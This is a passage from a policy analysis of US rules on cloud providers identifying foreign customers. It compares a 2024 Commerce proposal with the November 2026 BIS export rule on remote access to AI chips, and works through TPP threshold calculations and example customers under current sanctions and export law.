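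Neither review clearly covers the cloud proposal, because it was never in force. Opponents could still argue that a final rule would slow customers who rent servers for AI. Supporters could answer that the White House objected only to unnecessary obstacles, and that the budget office was to follow Trump's deregulation order, which exempts national security rules.

The prospects for the AI-training reports look worse under the plan. The White House praised Trump for revoking the AI order behind them, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also pursued part of the reports' purpose in another way, by asking the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and two White House offices to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. AGORA's text mentions no role for cloud providers in this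 work. These passages are fairly good evidence that the administration did not want to revive the reports, though the White House never mentioned them specifically.

The plan's omission of customer identification is harder to interpret. Lack of space can't explain it, since the plan includes a possible Clean Water Act permit for data centers and a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. The plan also cites Executive Order 14306 in a recommendation on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, so the omission can't be due to unawareness of the recent changes to the cyber emergency. But without the AI-training reports, the cloud rule is mainly about hackers who rent ordinary servers, and an AI plan could reasonably leave that out. The omission suggests that customer identification was not an AI priority, but it doesn't show that the administration had rejected it.

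### Customer checks for gene synthesis

The White House did recommend customer checks in another industry, gene synthesis, where companies make DNA to order. The DNA ordered could be part of a dangerous virus, and the White House warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. It recommended that every institution receiving federal research money use only synthesis providers with robust procedures for screening sequences and verifying customers. It wanted the government to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary statements of compliance. It also wanted a way for providers to share data about customers who might be fraudulent or malicious.

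Under the gene synthesis requirement, a university that wanted to keep its federal grants would have to buy from a provider that verifies customers, so providers that wanted its business would have to verify them. The 2024 cloud proposal would have directly required cloud providers to verify their customers. The government could take the gene synthesis approach to cloud computing by requiring federally funded researchers to rent servers only from companies that verify their customers, but the White House did not suggest this.

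One reading of the contrast is that the administration accepts customer checks in principle. Both policies are meant to keep malicious customers from buying a service that has many legitimate uses. The White House wanted verification even though someone ordering a pathogen could lie about their identity, just as a hacker could. The data-sharing recommendation goes further than the cloud proposal and is closer to the voluntary information sharing in section 3 of the 2021 order. That order is better evidence for this reading than the plan is, because it specifically concerns cloud customers.

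Alternatively, the administration may want customer checks only where the product itself is dangerous. Synthetic DNA can be hazardous when it leaves the laboratory, while the danger of a rented server depends on the software its user installs. A DNA provider can also examine the sequence, which gives it a second chance to stop a customer who passed the identity check with false papers, whereas cloud companies told Commerce that they can't see what customers run. The plan discusses cyberattacks and foreign access to computing but doesn't call for customer checks in either place, although it does for DNA synthesis.

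The chip recommendations count against this stricter reading. AI chips are general-purpose products and not dangerous in themselves, but the White House wanted officials to monitor what foreign buyers do with them. A better account is that the administration favors checks on products that are either hazardous or strategically scarce. That would cover synthetic DNA and access to large numbers of advanced chips, but not a cheap server that a hacker could rent in dozens of countries. This account is only an inference from one document, and it doesn't fit Trump's 2021 order, which covers cheap servers too.

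### The 2026 cyber strategy

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) does not mention the cloud rule or cloud companies' customers, although it would have been a more natural place to do so because the 2021 order is about cyberattacks. The word "cloud" appears once, in a promise to move federal networks to cloud services.

Some White House policies conflict with the rule. The White House promised to remove burdensome regulations and wrote that cyber defense should not become a "costly checklist". The rule's critics would probably describe a written identification program with annual certification that way. But the White House also promised to "uproot criminal infrastructure", which includes the servers hackers rent. Identity records could help with that, although the government could also seize servers or prosecute hackers without imposing new duties on providers.

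The White House also wanted incentives for companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks. That goal is closer to the 2024 proposal's abuse deterrence programs, which could exempt providers from identity checks, than to the checks themselves. If Commerce revived the rule, expanding that exemption, as several commenters had wanted, could make it fit the strategy better.

The cloud proposal's omission from Trump's cyber strategy means more than its omission from the AI plan, because Biden's officials had listed it in 2023 among the tasks for carrying out their own cyber strategy. But Trump's strategy is only about four pages long. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) calls it a high-level outline and notes that the action plan promised by the National Cyber Director did not appear with it. A single Commerce rule would more likely appear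 in the action plan, so its absence from the strategy is modest evidence of low priority and very weak evidence of abandonment.

Trump issued Executive Order 14390, on cybercrime and fraud, alongside the cyber strategy. *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for EDUCAUSE, an association of university technology staff, found no new regulatory obligations for the association's members in either document. That finding concerns universities rather than cloud companies, but the order is not known to have created any duty to identify cloud customers.

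### The AI orders of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to *Intel Report*, a quarterly briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, he told agencies to strengthen cyber defenses, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and develop voluntary frameworks for testing and securing frontier models. The briefing mentions no duty to identify cloud customers.

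The order also states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval of AI models. This fits the administration's preference for voluntary measures. It doesn't rule out the cloud proposal, however, because a provider can check a customer's identity without the government approving any model.

The framework for government review of frontier models was still confidential three months later, so outsiders could not check whether it covered customers who rent computing power. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump to release it. Whatever its contents, the framework could not have imposed the duties in the 2024 proposal, because it is voluntary.

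Trump followed the order on 5 June with a memorandum on national security agencies' own use of AI. Faegre Drinker's summary covers adopting commercial models, sharing data between agencies and ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The summary doesn't mention cloud customers, but this is almost no evidence about the rule's status, because a document about what the government buys is an unlikely place to address them.

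### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change of name does not affect cloud customers. The same day, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over frontier models: monitoring within the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. One aim is to stop the companies' models from hacking into other systems. Neither Mascellino nor Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which covers the same commitments, mentions identifying cloud customers.

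The Accord would have been a poor substitute for the cloud rule in any case. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign. The signatories accepted that making the measures law might eventually make sense, but those measures concern how a company controls its own models.

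Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the Accord's terms the same way. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A mandatory identity check conflicts with that attitude, but the attitude does not reliably predict security rules. Davis Polk had warned in 2025 that the administration's reluctance to regulate AI might not extend to export controls, and seven weeks after the Accord, BIS issued a binding export rule on remote access to chips.

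## The November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips

BIS's remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know it will rent large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Some data centers will therefore have to find out who their customers are, as US cloud providers would have had to do under the 2024 proposal. But the export rule has a different legal basis, concerns a narrower set of customers, and very probably does not cover chips that never leave the United States.

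### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control the movement of civilian goods, software and technology. In January 2009 it concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends data and gets results back, but the machine stays where it is. BIS took the similar view that letting foreigners use software on US servers was not an export as long as they could not download it or obtain its code, a license key or controlled technology.

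These opinions mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS began restricting exports of AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's A100 chip could still rent time on one. The AI company iFlyTek did this through cloud providers and other third parties, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies recounts in *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

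BIS closed part of the gap in 2023 by requiring a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China), even if the chips were going somewhere else. The requirement also covered companies whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with a data center in another country.

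That test applied only to whoever received the chips. A Chinese company needed a license to install the chips in its own data center in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

### Attempts to close the gap

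BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule extended chip licensing worldwide and added controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS would have exempted exports to one group of countries, approved most exports to a middle group, and refused most exports to countries such as China. BIS also meant the rule to limit China's use of offshore data centers.

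However, BIS was more cautious about restricting cloud services than chips. Under the conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile, data centers that BIS had approved to receive chips could rent out infrastructure for inference (running a finished model). BIS would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issued guidance on AI training. The guidance warned that exporters might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who supported such training might also need a license. The guidance applied existing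 controls and did not reverse the 2009 opinion, so a Chinese retailer could still generally rent chips abroad to train an ordinary chatbot.

In January 2026 BIS published a rule in the Federal Register on licenses for certain chip sales to China. To get the chips, the buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep prohibited parties from using them remotely. Because these checks were a condition of the sale, BIS could impose them without saying that remote access was an export. The rule also limits the seller's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments of the same product to American customers.

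Commerce withdrew a draft rule on AI chip exports from White House review at OIRA in March 2026. OIRA does not publish drafts under review, so it is unclear how much of the draft concerned remote access.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test to a different part of the EAR, so companies could reasonably wonder whether the test still applied once BIS stopped enforcing that rule. BIS explained in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied because it was older than the rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) adds that data centers that might have received chips without the necessary license did not have to stop using them, at least until BIS gave further notice. BIS (2026) limited this to bona fide operators who were otherwise following the rules.

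#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was meanwhile considering whether to give BIS explicit power over remote access. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the bill passed partly because many people saw a gap in the bureau's authority.

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, to let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology over the internet or through a cloud service. According to Baker McKenzie, the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

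The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but criticizes the Senate version, S. 3519, for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, by contrast, warns that such controls would probably also slow AI development in the United States.

Published summaries of the bill show no identity rule like the one proposed in 2024, but the bill could lead to similar checks. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) told companies they would need to verify customers and document transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology also expected more customer checks. Commerce could therefore end up requiring American cloud companies to identify many foreign customers under export law, without finishing the rule it proposed in 2024.

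congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on an unofficial site that tracks bills, records that the Senate referred the House bill to its Banking Committee. The Senate does not appear to have passed either version. If it does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will die and supporters will have to start again.

### How the rule works

BIS closed much of the gap without waiting for Congress. Its new control, 15 CFR § 744.24, makes a chip's license depend on what the data center will do with the chip, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export.

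BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the control to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a foreign country. The control covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

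The control also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment. The EAR usually exempt a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster warns that companies cannot use that exemption if they know of a prohibited use. For example, a server maker in Taiwan that knew of such a use could not avoid the control by putting American chips into an otherwise Taiwanese machine.

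The license requirement then depends on the supplier's "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center providing the restricted service. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A supplier can therefore still be found to have knowledge if it never asks a suspicious buyer about its customers. But a supplier that investigates properly and is deceived has a good argument that it did not know.

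The data center must also be serving a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary is therefore covered, even if its managers and address are Singaporean. For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong. Indirect service counts too, so an operator cannot escape the control just by selling its capacity through a reseller.

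The control mainly targets data centers in third countries, and BIS wrote that it applies to data centers "wherever located". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the covered data centers as being in the embargoed countries themselves.

The service must also exceed 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power. An operator must add up the computing it provides through "linked data centers", so it cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

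It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. BIS's explanation refers to computing for "an entity" and, a few sentences later, for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer, a data center could serve ten Chinese companies that each stay just below it, but if it applies to their total, the second or third customer could put the data center over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which would at least make the total easier to calculate.

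If all these conditions hold, the supplier must apply for a license, and BIS decides case by case. This is milder than a ban or a presumption of refusal, but BIS has considerable discretion.

A data center can also need a license long after its chips arrive. If an operator first serves only local companies and later starts renting large amounts of computing to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must then get a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This comes close to regulating the rental itself, but legally BIS is still controlling a change in the use of an exported chip. For that reason, Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows the older opinions without entirely overturning them.

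Operators that already provided such services before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". BIS can enforce this quite effectively against an operator that needs new chips every year, but has less leverage over one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the computing exclusively for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply. Exclusive use may be hard to check because cloud companies say they cannot see what customers run, and chips that rank videos can also train a language model. An operator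 may have to rely on contracts and what its customer tells it.

BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, which must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is broader than the headquarters test, because a company based in Singapore might have a large Chinese shareholder but no Chinese parent. That shareholder alone would not trigger the license requirement, but the supplier would have to know enough about the ownership to be sure the requirement did not apply.

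The rule also has parts that do not depend on remote access. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporters report on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

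### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

BIS introduced TPP in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. TPP is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,824.

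A data center can provide up to 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, to covered customers without exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000. For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is 333 chips. Large data centers hold tens of thousands of such chips, so an operator could reach the threshold by renting out a small part of one.

The other well-known threshold is the 10^26 operations in Biden's AI order, which Commerce might well have used for the AI-training reports. At peak, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. Assuming they achieve 40 percent of the peak rate, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second, they would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the work would still take more than five years.

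A customer would need around 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the export threshold, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers at the same 40 percent utilization. Biden's interim test also required a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 101,000 H100s, or 133 times the threshold.

TPP measures how much computing a customer can use at once, while the 10^26 figure counts operations over a whole training run. A covered company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the export threshold of 12 million TPP but performs less than a five-hundredth of 10^26 operations. Nearly every customer that trains a model with 10^26 operations in a reasonable time would exceed the export threshold, but most customers above the threshold would never come near 10^26. BIS's limit therefore also affects much smaller projects, including work on existing models.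 The rule doesn't burden most of the world's cloud customers because it covers only companies from certain countries.

Even with a low threshold, a customer could stay under it by splitting its rentals among providers, a problem CSET's researchers had raised about the AI-training reports. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers. This would be awkward for training one model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". It would work much better for running a finished model for many users, since each site could handle a share of the requests.

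### Do chips in the United States count?

The rule's restrictions very probably do not apply to chips in US data centers. An American cloud company that buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Virginia has not exported, reexported or transferred them within a foreign country. BIS describes its aim as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers", and its summary refers to restrictions on supplying "overseas data centers".

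The phrase "wherever located" describes the destination of chips in a transaction that the rule already covers, and is most naturally read as including every foreign country, friendly or not. It is still the best argument for a broader reading, but if BIS had wanted to control purely domestic rentals, it would also have had to explain how they could be exports despite its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

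If an operator closely links an American site to a foreign data center over a network, the computing it provides from the American site might still count toward the foreign site's threshold. Operators with such networks have good reason to ask BIS about this during the comment period.

The January 2025 conditions for approved data centers had tied restrictions on inference abroad to equivalent restrictions at home. BIS has now restricted large-scale remote access to chips abroad without a matching export rule for American data centers, which could give some Chinese customers a reason to rent in the United States instead. Sanctions and controls on military uses still apply there, but there is no general duty to check whether a foreign customer has a Chinese parent. The Remote Access Security Act is partly meant to fill this gap, since the Institute for Security and Technology describes the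 bill as covering some foreign access to computing hosted in the United States.

### Comparison with the 2024 proposal

| | The 2024 proposal | The remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed, not in force | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Legal authority | IEEPA and Executive Order 13984 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Who must act | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | Chip suppliers and data center operators |
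| Place | US providers' services, including on servers they own abroad | Data centers outside the United States, on the better reading |
| Customers covered | All foreign persons, including individuals | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Trigger | Opening an account; for reports, training a large AI model | Access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
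| Main duty | Verify identity and keep records; report AI training | Investigate customers and get a license |

Unlike the 2024 proposal, the remote-access rule does not draw its legal authority from the cyber emergency, so it would remain in force if the President let the emergency lapse.

The difference in authority also let BIS move quickly. The 2021 order required Commerce to take public comments before issuing its cloud rules, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from that requirement, so BIS could issue an interim final rule. The act also exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency rules, which will make the rule harder to challenge.

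The customers barely overlap. A hacker who rents one cheap server under a false name uses far less than 12 million TPP, and an individual has no headquarters or parent company. The remote-access rule therefore does almost nothing about the problem described in the 2021 order. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have had to identify a Chinese AI company but could still have served it unless the Secretary of Commerce imposed special measures.

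The export rule is most closely connected to the AI-training reports, because both concern foreigners who use rented chips to build dangerous AI. BIS lists cyber-espionage and cyberattacks among the uses it wants to prevent. But it no longer needs to know what a customer is training, because the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets. That avoids much of the difficulty commenters found in the 2024 reports, although the exception for recommender systems brings some of it back.

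BIS presents the data center control as a "logical extension" of its existing chip controls rather than as a continuation of the cloud proposal. The rule's summary and list of main changes mention neither the 2021 order nor the 2024 proposal. A mention elsewhere in the 132-page document would not change the proposal's status.

The rule is also weak evidence of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plans for the proposal. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If other departments did most of the drafting, the rule shows that the White House cared about Chinese access to chips, but not that BIS's own staff had resumed work on customer identification.

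### Reactions

Congressional critics of China welcomed the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Chairman John Moolenaar called it an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Johnson links the rule's timing to scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

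China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the release without specifying any, according to EconoTimes. Singapore has more immediate decisions to make because it is one of the five countries that now face the separate license requirement, and it has many data centers serving foreign companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was reviewing the controls. BIS has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or tightening their access to chips.

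The most serious legal criticism so far comes from Morrison Foerster and concerns several assertions BIS made about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm considers these assertions significant but contestable. If BIS treats some of those projects as violations, operators could face penalties for services they believed the 2009 and 2014 opinions allowed. They would have a reasonable defense if they only rented out computing, but a weaker one if they obtained the chips by hiding who would use them.

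A company might also argue that BIS lacked any power to control remote access, since the House had passed a bill to grant that power. This argument is not very strong, because courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law, and BIS based its control on the movement and use of chips, which it already regulated. The argument would be stronger against the part of the rule on existing services, where an operator may not have moved or changed anything since the rule came out.

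BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key issues for industry. But existing operators cannot wait for BIS to settle these issues, because their licensing deadline falls only 29 days after the comment period ends.

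## What US cloud providers must do about customer identity in December 2026

No federal rule in force in December 2026 requires US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Sanctions and export controls still require providers to turn away certain customers and refuse certain uses, and require some providers to find out who is behind a large order for computing power. These duties concern particular people, places and uses, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered any foreigner who opened an account.

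### The duties that apply now

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and companies that Americans may not do business with. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by listed persons, and separate sanctions bar most business with countries such as North Korea and Iran. A US provider that rents a server to a listed person can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. A provider that freezes a listed person's property or rejects a prohibited transaction must generally report this to OFAC within ten business days.

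OFAC does not prescribe an identity check. A provider can compare the names, postal addresses and internet addresses it already has with the sanctions list, and no general rule requires it to verify the names. This screening can miss even honest customers. In 2020 Amazon agreed to pay OFAC $134,523, partly because its software had missed retail orders from Crimea where the customer had spelled the region "Krimea".

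Export controls add limits that depend on what the provider knows. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the May 2025 guidance on AI training covers services as well as shipments of chips. A provider may therefore need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that it is helping a company from Macau or a D:5 country train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, apparently even if no chip crosses a border. But a provider with no reason for suspicion doesn't have to investigate every foreign customer.

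The same guidance gives chip suppliers a reason to ask cloud companies about their users, because it counts it as a warning sign if a cloud company does not affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Gibson Dunn calls the guidance "regulatory in effect", and a cloud company that wants more chips may well have to answer such questions.

The remote-access rule goes further for data centers abroad, where suppliers and operators may need a license to serve large Chinese customers. For direct sales of chips, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises exporters to comply with the headquarters test by tracing their customers' ultimate owners, wherever those customers operate.

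The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China explicitly requires customer checks, but only as a condition of the sale. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. This is the closest requirement in force to the 2024 proposal, but it doesn't apply to an American company renting out chips in the United States.

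Finally, a provider must hand over customer records when investigators obtain the necessary subpoena or court order. That duty covers only records the provider already has, so the provider doesn't have to collect customers' passports in case the FBI asks for them later.

### What providers check by choice

Large providers check some customer details for their own reasons. Amazon Web Services asks new customers for an email address, a postal address, a telephone number and a payment card, and confirms the telephone number with a code. Microsoft uses a telephone number and a card to check people who open free Azure accounts. Google may ask for an identity document to verify a customer's payment details.

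These checks work well against people who don't intend to pay, but they are much weaker evidence of identity. A telephone code shows that the customer controls the number, not that the name on the account is real, and a stolen card can pass until its owner notices. In 2024, the Department of Commerce believed that many providers already collected the information it wanted to require. If so, its proposal would mainly have added verification, records and annual certifications.

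Providers usually know much more about their biggest customers. Amazon gives new accounts low limits on its most powerful chips, so customers have to request more. A customer who wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate a contract and show that they can pay. But a provider can relax any of these checks as long as it still complies with sanctions and export controls.

### Five customers under the proposal and under present law

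The table treats the 2024 proposal as if Commerce had finalized it unchanged. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on an unsettled interpretation or on a standard Commerce never set.

| Customer | Under the 2024 proposal | Under present law | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hacker with a false name, one small server in Virginia | The provider verifies identity.* It reports the account to Commerce if it cannot. | The provider must not serve a sanctioned person. It has no general duty to verify or report. | The hacker's real name |
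| Chinese-headquartered company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | A US provider verifies the company and its owners. A local operator probably has no duty.* | The chip supplier or operator must learn where the customer and its parent are based, and apply to BIS for a license. | Hidden ownership and what the company runs |
| The same company, 1,000 H100s in Oregon | The provider verifies the company and its owners. It probably files no AI-training report.* | The provider very probably needs no license.* Sanctions and the limits on weapons and military intelligence still apply. | What the company runs |
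| French company, training above 10^26 operations in Virginia | The provider verifies the company and probably reports the training to Commerce.* | The provider checks for sanctions. It has no general duty to report the training. | The model's capabilities |
| Singapore reseller with customers the US provider never sees | The reseller verifies its customers. The US provider certifies the reseller's program to Commerce. | The US provider must avoid serving sanctioned persons. The remote-access rule may apply to chips abroad.* | The customers' identities |

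#### The hacker in Virginia

Under the proposal, a provider could check a customer's identity with documents, by other means, or both. Commerce never specified how much checking would be enough, so a hacker with a good forged passport might well be able to rent a server.

The government would not automatically receive a customer's name. If the provider verified the customer, it would keep the customer's details for investigators to request. If it couldn't, its yearly certification would have to include the date it opened the account, what it was doing to verify the customer and when it would close the account if that failed.

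Today he can rent the server with an email address and a card. If he is under sanctions, the provider may have broken the law without knowing it, and screening a false name will probably not reveal this. After an attack, investigators might find only the email address, a stolen card number and some login records. The proposal would have given them more evidence, such as a copy or description of the forged passport and the place from which he said he would use the server.

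#### The Chinese company in Malaysia

A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the remote-access rule's limit of 12 million. Since one customer with that many exceeds the limit alone, it doesn't matter here whether BIS counts customers separately or together. A thousand weaker chips would exceed the limit only if each had a TPP above 12,000.

The operator must therefore find out where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The operator or its chip supplier then needs a license, unless the exception for recommender systems applies. If the service predates the rule, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to get one.

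BIS treats this rental more leniently than a sale. It promises to review each application for the rental on its merits. If the Chinese company instead bought the chips for its own data center in Malaysia, BIS would start from a presumption of denial under the licensing policy published in January (Federal Register, 2026).

The 2024 proposal might not have covered this customer. It applied to US providers and the foreign resellers of their services, so a Malaysian company renting out its own machines would have had no duties. It also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US providers, although the Department of Commerce counted foreign branches of American companies as US persons. If an American cloud company ran the data center, whether the proposal applied could depend on which of its companies signed the contract and whether a local subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

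#### The same company in Oregon

If the company rents the same chips in Oregon, the provider very probably doesn't need an export license. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the older headquarters test as applying to "all destinations outside the United States". The bureau's November press release says the new rule addresses "data centers in third countries". Both statements support the narrower reading of "wherever located".

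The provider must still refuse the company if sanctions bar serving it. The provider may also need a license if it has reason to know that it is helping to train a model for Chinese military intelligence. Otherwise it can rent out the chips without asking who owns the company.

The company could probably also take a finished general-purpose model back to its home country, because BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights in November, as Morrison Foerster reports. Gibson Dunn noted in 2025 that models specially trained to provide controlled technology might be treated differently.

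In this case, the proposal would have gone further than present law by requiring the provider to verify the company and its owners before serving it. An AI-training report would have been unlikely if Commerce had adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, because 1,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed would need about eight years to perform that many. A lower threshold could have made a report necessary.

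#### The French company in Virginia

A provider would probably know its customer well before renting out the roughly 32,500 H100s needed to finish this training in 90 days, so an identity check would add little. The proposal's main effect here would have been to make the provider report the training to Commerce within 15 days.

Even that answer is somewhat uncertain, because Commerce never published the technical conditions for a reportable model. But the provider couldn't have avoided a report by getting its abuse deterrence program approved, because the exemption for approved programs explicitly didn't cover AI-training reports.

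Under present law, the provider screens the company for sanctions and has no general duty to tell Commerce about the training. The remote-access rule doesn't apply because the chips are in Virginia and France is not a D:5 country. The European Commission may learn more than the US government does, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations that they place on the European market.

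#### The reseller in Singapore

Under the proposal, the Singapore reseller would have to verify its foreign customers. The US provider would name the reseller and certify its program to Commerce, but would not have to check the customers itself.

The proposal set a deadline for handing over the reseller's written program but none for the customer records. The records could have stayed in Singapore, and American investigators might have needed the reseller's cooperation or Singapore's help to get them.

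Today a US provider has no general duty to make its resellers verify their customers' identities, but selling through a reseller doesn't shield it from liability for sanctions violations. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC nearly $3 million over sales of software and services to sanctioned customers, many in Russia and Crimea. OFAC found that Microsoft had sold through other companies and sometimes lacked complete or accurate information about who the end customers were. A careful provider will therefore ask its resellers for end customers' names or make them promise to screen those customers.

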